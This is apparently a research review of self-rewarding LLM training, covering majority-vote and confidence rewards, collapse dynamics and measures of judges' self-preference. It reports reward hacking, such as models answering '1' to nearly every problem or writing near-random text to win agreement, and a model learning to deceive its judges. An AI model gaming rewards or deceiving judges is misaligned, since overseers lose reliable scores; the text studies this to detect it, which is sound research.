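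Training can't reproduce all of this error. If an answer won because one judgment happened to be generous, it has no special feature for DPO to reinforce. But DPO can reinforce a feature that consistently raises the score. Suppose 1% of answers contain a phrase that always gets the top score. With four independent answers per prompt, the phrase will appear in the winner for about 4% of prompts. If training on those winners raises the share of answers containing the phrase to 10%, it will appear in 34% of the next round's winners.

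If the number of answers per prompt and the size of the scoring errors stay fixed, selection adds the same amount to the winners' gap in every round. A gap that keeps growing among randomly sampled answers must therefore come from a change in the writer or the judge. To separate the two effects, researchers can measure the gap on all of a round's answers, on the winners chosen from them, and on a random sample from the newly trained model. The winners' gap minus the gap on all the answers is selection's contribution, and the new model's gap shows how much of that contribution persists after training.

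## Can a model's agreement with itself replace an outside score?

Outside ratings are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply them, so researchers have looked for substitutes that come from the model itself. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own words. Consistency is agreement between two rankings of the same answers, made either by successive versions of the model or by two scoring methods within one version. All three can help indicate whether an answer is correct, especially early in training. But training can also raise vote agreement, confidence and consistency while the answers stay wrong or get worse, so these measures can't replace an outside score.

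### Majority vote as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using the model's own majority answers instead of a judge to score its solutions. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise.

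This invented example has two problems and eight solutions to each.

| Problem | Answers before training | Reward | Accuracy | Answers after training | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 17 = 221 | 221 five times, 211 three times | 63% | 63% | 221 eight times | 100% | 100% |
| 18 × 23 = 414 | 404 four times, 414 three times, 424 once | 50% | 38% | 404 eight times | 100% | 0% |
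| Both | | 56% | 50% | | 100% | 50% |

A unanimous answer gets full reward whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the gap between reward and accuracy has grown from 6 points to 50. This reward can't be lower than accuracy, because the most common answer is always at least as common as the right one.

Collecting more votes helps only if the right answer is already the likeliest. Let Δ be the right answer's probability minus that of its closest rival. If Δ is positive and there are K possible answers, *Label-free steering* (2026) gives this bound for G votes:

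P(majority is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−GΔ² / 2).

With five possible answers and a margin of Δ = 0.2, 256 votes keep the chance of a wrong majority below about 2.4%. If Δ is negative, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with voting, accuracy on three held-out competition tests roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, voting did as well as training with the answer key. On the third and hardest set, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The self-reward jumped at about the same time. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, since it guarantees agreement.

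*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the hardest training set, about 174 problems with known answers, and this was enough to find a good stopping point. They also stabilised training, with similar accuracy, by taking the votes once from the original model and keeping those labels fixed. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they used the model's own level of agreement to decide which problems were easy.

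### Why wrong votes can still teach

If each problem trained a separate model, a wrong majority could only become more entrenched. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why the real outcome is often better. Each training update combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out. In the simplest case, where a random share ε of the answer key's verdicts are flipped, the expected update is

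(1 − 2ε) · G,

where G is the update with correct verdicts. With 30% of the verdicts flipped, the update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models. The expected update from majority votes matched the one from the answer key to within measurement error. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimate that the combined update raised expected accuracy on 82% of those problems. This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own votes even when many of them are wrong.

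The result covers only single updates, and over a whole run the model trained with the answer key still finished ahead. It also depends on the errors being unrelated to each other. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share of verdicts by a rule, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A misconception that affects many problems would presumably do similar damage.

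### How collapse spreads

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses how a shared error can take over. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv.

u_i applies only to that problem. v is shared by all the problems, such as a general preference for one number, and λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. Each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives signal from every problem. While most problems have no settled answer, a small random shift in v tips some votes the same way, and those votes then push v further. This feedback stops once each problem has its own settled answer, but settling takes longer with more problems.

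Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · g),

where δ is the size of the initial random shift and g is larger when the model starts out less confident. In one set of simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ would cut that to roughly a quarter. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a loop is safe.

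The theory would explain a puzzling result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The theory also fits the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues found, if errors start out unrelated and become shared later. Neither study followed one run through both stages, so the link between them is still a conjecture.

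Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out the shared direction, and collapse returned when the direction was restored. This strongly supports the mechanism, at least in a toy network. The best predictions of which networks would collapse, based on their untrained state, were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

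One natural remedy, rewarding the network for varied answers across problems, kept its answers balanced, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Watching for one repeated answer would therefore miss some collapses.

### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards don't require a vote. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. An answer scores high when the model strongly favours one next token at each step.

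*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared self-certainty, majority voting and answer keys as training rewards for Qwen and Llama models. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting improved maths and science results only for the maths-specialised Qwen models, although a general-purpose Qwen model gained on science before collapsing after 500 steps as its outputs converged.

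In the same study, Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed wrong labels by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted this way. The other 30% still provided outside information, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to self-supervision. But together with the stable results from fixed votes, it suggests that labels that change as the model trains are more dangerous than fixed labels that are wrong.

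Results depend heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.2 3B could learn from majority votes after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and learned much more if it had also had extra maths pretraining. He et al. found that every internal reward they tested first raised accuracy and then lowered it, and that the timing depended mainly on the starting model. They argue that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only if the answers it is more confident in are more likely to be correct.

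### What does the convergence theory prove?

The most formal case for internal signals comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their loop has no judge and no rubric. The reward for answer y to prompt x in round t is the model's own log-probability,

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x).

Each round uses n examples, each a prompt with two sampled answers, and a variant of DPO that fits the size of the reward difference. Call the model unsure on a prompt if it gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, the share of such prompts is at most, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

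1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability the model gives its most likely answer. The constant c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round, that training can reach the ideal updated model, and that the constant β in the loss is small enough for the sample size.

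Quadrupling n halves the factor 1/√n, and the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. However, the bound concerns only the model's confidence in its most likely answer, which may be wrong. A model that always answers 404 to 18 × 23 satisfies the bound, although the correct answer is 414. Convergence here means stability, so guaranteeing correctness would require the further assumption that the most likely answer is right.

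Extra training rounds reduce the starting model's influence, but this can at most halve the bound. Because c covers the starting model too, 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀, so the term that fades is never larger than the one that remains.

The bound is also loose for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With c that small, √(nc) reaches 1 only at about 38,000 examples per round. The theory helps explain how a model's confidence in its answers grows, but it gives little reason to expect the gap between self-assigned and outside scores to stay small.

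### Do successive rounds rank answers the same way?

In a loop with preference pairs, two versions of the model can rank the same answers, and Kendall's τ can measure how well the rankings agree. It is the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

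In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) measured this for self-rewarding on Llama-3, with five answers per prompt. They ranked answers by DPO's implicit reward, meaning how much more probable an answer had become since the start, because models of this size judged poorly when prompted for scores. The rank correlation τ was −0.22 between M₁ and M₂ and −0.08 between M₂ and M₃. The two versions chose the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, when chance would give 5%.

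The negative signs are doubtful. For the same comparisons, the paper reports Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.50, and with five untied answers the two statistics can't differ that much. At least one must be wrong or be defined differently. The small overlap in best and worst answers is better evidence that the rankings were unstable.

It is less clear that unstable rankings predict worse answers. Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests hardly changed, from 80.2% for M₁ to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%, but the published agreement figures cover only Llama-3.

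CREAM weakens the training signal when successive rankings differ. With this change, τ rose to 0.84 between M₂ and M₃, and Llama-3's accuracy reached 83.4%. But Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy was still no higher than 70%. A τ of 0.84 means that the two versions ranked 92% of pairs the same way. If both figures held for the same pairs, both versions would have misranked at least 22% of them. High agreement can also mean that the model changed very little in a round, since a model that learned nothing would have a τ of 1.

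### Do two scoring methods inside one model agree?

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares two ways of judging responses, the prompted judge and DPO's implicit reward, within the same version of Mistral-7B. Over three rounds, the two disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on and 50% to 52% of new pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

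Agreement was still informative, because the preferred answer was more often right on pairs where both methods agreed. If the methods have accuracies p and q and err independently,

P(right, given agreement) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

If two methods pick the better response 60% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right on 78% of the pairs where they agree. If they make the same mistakes, the benefit disappears. In ordinary self-rewarding with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, accuracy on the agreed pairs gradually fell from round to round. Anyone using agreement as a filter would therefore need fresh outside labels to check whether it still worked.

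### The self-internalization gap

The most promising internal signal so far checks whether the model has absorbed a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. It then computes the probability of those same answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = mean( ℓ_without − ℓ_with ),

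where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. It is normally negative. If ℓ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. As Δ approaches zero, the model answers without the rubric much as it would with it. Despite the name, this quantity involves no self-assigned or outside scores.

In four training runs on medical and science questions, Δ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores of an outside panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. When a weak judge supplied the reward, the training score kept rising almost to the end, while Δ and the panel's score both peaked midway. In these runs, Δ would have been a much better guide than the training score to when to stop training.

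The judge that supplied the reward was a separate model, though, and each set-up was run only once. Agreement with the panel also meant agreement on how well answers met the rubric, and a signal that tracks the rubric score can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

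Self-judging adds another difficulty, because the model uses the same parameters to write answers and interpret the rubric. If it learns to treat confident phrasing as satisfying the rubric, it may write that way with or without the rubric in view, and Δ would improve. Even a model that gives the same answer to everything has a Δ of zero, the best possible value. The study checked that answers written with the rubric in view did not deteriorate during its runs, and a self-judging loop would need the same check against outside scores.

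A convincing test would include some self-judged runs in which the gap between self-assigned and outside scores grows and others in which it doesn't. The gap grew in three of Zhou's five Gemma runs. Researchers would fix a stopping rule based on Δ in advance, apply it to several runs, and compare the chosen stopping points with blind human ratings from every round. The rule would have to stop the runs with a growing gap near their peak human rating and let the others continue. Researchers should also test the rule with the single general rubric of the original self-rewarding loop, because the published runs used detailed rubrics written for each prompt, and a general rubric may change the model's answers too little for Δ to be informative.

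## Is the gap favouritism toward the model's own work?

A growing gap between self-assigned and outside scores has at least three possible explanations. The judge may have become more generous toward every answer. The answers may have become more convincing, so that any judge would overrate them. Or the model may overrate its own answers more than comparable answers from other models, which is self-favouring.

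Self-favouring can appear in either judge drift or unearned gain, so splitting the gap's growth into these two parts doesn't show whether favouritism caused it. A later judge may raise its scores only for its own answers, which counts as drift. A frozen judge that consistently scores its own style higher will also overrate the answers more as training makes them more typical of that style, which counts as unearned gain.

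Favouritism here means a pattern in the scores. A gap between self-assigned and outside scores doesn't show that a model has a motive, recognises its own work or believes its answers are good.

### Adding control answers

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a fixed set of control answers from an unrelated model and a judge from an unrelated model family. Each explanation predicts a different change in overrating between rounds.

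| Explanation | Self-judge, own answers | Self-judge, control answers | Unrelated judge, the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More generous judge | Rises | Rises equally | No change |
| More convincing answers | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Self-favouring | Rises | No change | No change |

In the invented example used earlier, judge M₃ scores M₃'s answers 0.5 higher than judge M₁ does. If M₃ also scores the controls 0.4 higher than M₁ does, only 0.1 of the drift is specific to the model's own answers. With c for the controls,

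self-specific drift = [s(3,3) − s(1,3)] − [s(3,c) − s(1,c)].

This calculation needs no outside scores because both judges score the same answers, so the true quality cancels out. Outside scores are still needed to tell whether the extra 0.1 is a mistake.

The controls should have scores in the same range as the model's own answers. Controls near the maximum have little room to rise, so a model that had become more generous to all answers would seem to favour its own. Subtracting one change from the other also adds noise. If each change has an independent margin of error of 0.1, the difference has a margin of about 0.14, so a result of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

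### Measures that allow for strictness and quality

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, had nine models carry out 178 real scientific requests. Three judges scored the results out of 10 without being told which model had produced them, and two of the judges were also among the nine models. For those two, the researchers calculated a double difference:

SP = [s(j, own) − s(j, others)] − [s(peers, own) − s(peers, others)].

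Here s(j, own) is judge j's average score for its own work, and s(peers, own) is the other judges' average score for it. The first bracket is how much higher judge j scores its own work than the other models' work, and the second is the same difference in the other judges' scores. A judge that is equally strict with everyone gets zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work 7.90 on average and the other models' work about 5.05, a lead of 2.85 points. The other two judges put its lead at 2.02, so its SP, the difference between the two leads, is +0.83. Grok 4.5's was only +0.11. The ordinary gap would have been misleading for Sol, because it scored its own work 0.2 points lower than the other judges did but scored most of the other models' work far lower than they did.

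A judge that spreads its scores more widely would also get a positive SP. If Sol had made every difference between models 1.4 times as large as its peers did, its lead of 2.02 would have become 2.83 without any favouritism. But a wider spread can't be the whole explanation, because the other judges rated Claude Opus 5 slightly above Sol, at about 8.2, while Sol gave it 6.40, 1.5 points below its own work. No human scored the results, so Sol could also have been right about flaws that its peers overlooked.

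A ratio is another option. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, started from O(J,G), the share of the criteria failed by model G that judge J wrongly marks as met. They then divided:

ratio = O(J,J) / average of O(J,G) over unrelated models.

A value of 1 means that the judge overrates its own failures no more than other models' failures. Programs determined the true verdicts on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and on LiveCodeBench, which tests coding. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the reference was a majority vote of five judges.

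GPT-5's ratio was 1.47 on IFEval (not significant, 95% interval 0.48 to 2.53), 20.15 on LiveCodeBench and 1.54 on HealthBench. The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because ratios become very large when a judge rarely makes mistakes, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct. For example, a judge that wrongly credits 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20, while a judge that wrongly credits 60% and 50% has a ratio of 1.2, although the difference is about 10 percentage points in both cases.

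The ratio is therefore awkward for tracking a self-rewarding loop. A judge that comes to accept 80% of the control failures can't have a ratio above 1.25, so growing leniency could make self-favouring appear to shrink. A high ratio can also sometimes come from a repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it judges, and so miss its own bug more often than another model's. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for problem difficulty and judge quality.

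For comparisons between two answers, the simplest measure is preference minus true win rate:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer) − P(its own answer is really better).

One way to measure a model's bias is to subtract how often its answer deserves to win from how often it picks that answer, so a model that picks its own answer 60% of the time when it deserves to win 45% of the time has a bias of 15 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this measure mixes self-favouring with poor judging. A model's wrong answers come from questions that are hard for it, and when judging those questions it may pick a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

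Their remedy is a matched control. They take the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference. The measure becomes

excess = P(picks its own worse answer) − P(picks another model's worse answer).

On AlpacaEval, for example, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own worse answer with an average probability of 37.6%. The control accounted for all but 4.9 points of this.

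Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. However, the reductions ranged from 47% to 167%, and a reduction above 100% means that the judge preferred the other model's worse answer to its own. Such cases raise the average, even though much of the self-preference remains in others. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, still had an excess of 23 points on a test of exam questions.

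Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. On AlpacaEval, the excess was about zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and rose to 9.2 points at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This matters for self-rewarding because developers would mostly want to use it on capable models. The control is imperfect because two answers that both lose to the same reference can still differ in quality.

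### Conclusions depend on the measure

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applied several measures to the same verdicts. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The main measure is

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge,

so a value of +1 means that a model placed its own answer one position higher than the others did. These are the results for four of the eight models.

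| Judge | Rank bias | Own score minus outside score (0–5 scale) | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra appears modest when scoring its own work, but its rankings show more self-favouritism than those of any other judge except Sol. This is probably because Terra scores strictly and is even stricter with its competitors, though the judges' rankings did not have to follow their scores. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely preferred its own answers, but it ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

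Claude Opus 5 has a high win rate partly because every judge rated its answers highly. This also makes its rank bias hard to interpret, because ranks, like scores, have an upper limit. The other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could have moved them up by at most one place, and it did so almost every time.

All eight judges had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places, and the bias was about the same without a rubric. But physicians had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't determine whether the models or their peers were right. A model may write the kind of answer it considers good and disagree with other judges only because their standards differ.

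Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that many models are biased against their own answers. They paired answers that two outside judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They recorded how often a model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted the rate at which the model picked a designated answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured the other answers and 3 were close to zero. The results ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

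The subtraction corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They designate each answer in a pair in turn, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for a preference for length or style, because that preference averages out over the designated answers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own work.

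Whether a model appears to favour its own work can depend heavily on the measure and task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers in this test. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook failures in its own code as in unrelated models' code, but its ratios on the other two benchmarks were close to 1.

The clearest null result comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and wrote no text of their own. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source hidden. Using selections removed differences in wording but left each model with a recognisable pattern of choices.

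Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge liked its selections too. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted

score = β₀ + β · (own selection) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect.

The judge effect accounts for how strict each judge is, and the selector effect accounts for the quality of each selector's selections, so β estimates how much judges favour their own selections beyond that. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Two judges gave nearly all selections one of two adjacent scores, and without them β fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

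That is good evidence against a general tendency on this task, but individual judges may still favour themselves. When the researchers let the effect vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. An average near zero could therefore combine judges that favour themselves with others that do the opposite, much as in the equal-quality test. The design also removes the models' own prose, so it can't detect a preference for their own way of writing.

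Authorship labels alone changed the scores. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. Showing the models' names in the medical study, however, slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places, perhaps because a name raises scores only if the judge recognises it as its own. A self-rewarding loop can avoid this labelling effect by leaving authorship out of the judging prompt.

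### Do the same answers fool other judges?

Having unrelated judges rescore a model's answers from before and after training can help show why a gap grows. Zhou did this for the Qwen model that trained on its own verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last column gives Wang's measure of depth, which is the rise in that share divided by the largest rise possible.

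| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

Llama and Gemma were not judging their own work, so self-favouring can't explain why they accepted more wrong answers after training. The share they accepted rose by an average of 12 points, about half the self-judge's rise. Gemma's absolute rise was much smaller than the self-judge's, but Gemma had less room to rise from the start. Of the 255 wrong answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma all newly accepted after training, 117 were for questions where none of the three had accepted the model's earlier answer.

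The self-judge's scores still rose the most, and its closest relative's rose almost as much. Favouritism toward the model's own work, or its family's, would produce this pattern. But the self-judge also supplied the reward. DPO trained the model on answers that this judge accepted, so the answers should exploit its weaknesses most, as they would with any judge used for the reward.

Another of Zhou's experiments supports the second explanation. He trained the same model with Qwen, Llama and Gemma as judges, counting an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. Llama must therefore have accepted at least 73.3% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 48.0% of the untrained model's wrong answers in the table. Once Llama's verdicts were part of the reward, its acceptance rate seems to have risen about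 as much as the self-judge's had. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from samples of different sizes.

When Gemma trained on its own verdicts, an unrelated judge's acceptance of its wrong answers rose about as much as Gemma's own. In the runs where scores inflated, Gemma's acceptance of its wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. A Qwen judge rescored two of those runs, and its acceptance rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. The Qwen judge's rate stayed flat in a run without inflation. I see little in this comparison that favouritism is needed to explain.

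### Gaps under separate judges

Training against a judge from another model family also tests this, because the judge can't favour its own work in the ordinary sense. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and the gap between its scores and those of the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, scores from Claude fell by about 22 points from their peak.

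They also found a partial remedy unrelated to authorship. At each training step, they left a random subset of the rubric's criteria out of the reward, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones each time. Leaving out about half reduced the gap between the judges on science questions late in training from 37.2 to 29.5 points, so part of the overrating came from using a fixed set of criteria.

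*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on general instructions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to imitate a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models. When the Qwen3 judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the top score of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Some of the trained models were also from the Qwen family, so the clearest test of favouritism is Llama-3.1-8B, which is unrelated to its judges.

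The result was more troubling when judges reasoned before scoring. The stronger judge's ratings rose along with the training judge's, but Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's outputs and found that it had learned to deceive both judges. The small gap between the two judges' ratings was therefore misleading. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rated the outputs highly on a separate benchmark.

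Like Wang's experiments with separate judges, these results show that a large gap can develop without self-favouring. When a model does judge itself, self-favouring could still contribute to the gap alongside other causes. The sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different tasks, judges and training methods.

### A preference for familiar style

The most direct evidence that a model's own style can raise the scores it gives comes from the translation study by Xu and colleagues. In a paraphrase test, models overrated translations once these were rewritten in the models' own style. The translations came from elsewhere, so the models weren't simply failing to detect their own mistakes. The researchers conclude that models may favour text that mirrors their own style.

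However, a paraphrase may also read more smoothly while keeping the original mistakes, and any judge might score smoother text higher. A test that isolates a model's preference for its own style would need two models to rewrite the same translations and then score both sets of rewrites. If each model gave its own rewrites a larger advantage than the other model gave them, and human ratings did not justify the difference, general fluency would be an unlikely explanation.

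A constant preference for familiar style could also widen the gap from round to round, but the paraphrase test shows at most that the model has this preference at one point in time.

### Following self-favouring across rounds

None of the controlled self-preference studies described above followed a model through successive rounds of self-rewarding; they measured finished models. Zhou's before-and-after rescoring comes closest. His published figures allow a rough double difference, because the Qwen and Gemma judges each scored wrong answers from both models.

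| Judge | Qwen's wrong answers accepted | Gemma's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% → 91% | 35% → 63% |
| Gemma | 76% → 92% | 54% → about 79% |

Before training, the Qwen judge accepted Qwen's wrong answers 30 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The Gemma judge also accepted Qwen's more often, by 22 points. The difference between these two gaps, 8 points, is the extra credit associated with judging one's own work. After training, the gaps were 28 points (91 − 63) and 13 points (92 − 79), so the extra credit was 15 points.

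This 7-point rise is weak evidence that self-favouring grew. The Gemma figures cover only runs where scores inflated, and the two models answered different numbers of test questions. The Gemma judge had also nearly reached 100% on Qwen's answers, so it had little room to become more lenient toward them. And each model had trained against its own judge, so the rise includes any gain from exploiting that judge.

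A better experiment would train each of two models against both judges, using several random seeds for each of the four combinations. If the judges stay frozen, how much more the gap grows when a model trains against its own judge would measure self-favouring separately from the effect of supplying the reward. Repeating the self-judging runs with a judge that changes along with the model would show how much further the gap grows. In every round, both judges should also score the same control answers, and people should blindly rate a sample of all the answers.
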